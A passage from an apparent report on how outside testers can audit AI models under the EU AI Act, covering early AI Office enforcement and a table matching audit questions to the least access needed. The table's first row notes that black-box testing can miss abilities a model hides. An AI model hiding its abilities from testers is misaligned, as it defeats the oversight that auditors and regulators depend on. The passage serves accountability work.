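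Enforcement began quickly. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

None of this gives an outside tester the records. A summary of training content might list answers from the company's own models as training data, but it probably wouldn't show which reward led ChatGPT to mention goblins so often. But anyone can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach by a model's maker, so a failure found with ordinary questions could lead an official to ask for those records.

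### The least access for each question

Testers may be able to find out when a product changed without privileged access if they saved its earlier answers. Otherwise, they have to ask the company for its logs. Questions about training are the hardest to answer. Records can show that a company used certain data or rewarded certain answers, but proving that this caused a behavior may require retraining the model without that data or those rewards. Because results vary with the random seed, one retraining run may not be enough.

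| Question | Least access that can answer it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fail? | Black-box access | Questions can miss rare failures and abilities the model hides |
| On what does it fail? | Black-box access, with question types defined in advance | The answer covers only the types somebody tested |
| Since when? | Black-box access, plus answers saved before the change | Saved answers give a range of dates, and only logs give the exact one |
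| In which component? | A setting that switches the component off, or else the weights and the serving software | The weights alone leave out filters, routing and hidden instructions |
| Because of what training? | Training data and records | Proof may require retraining, which usually only the company can do |
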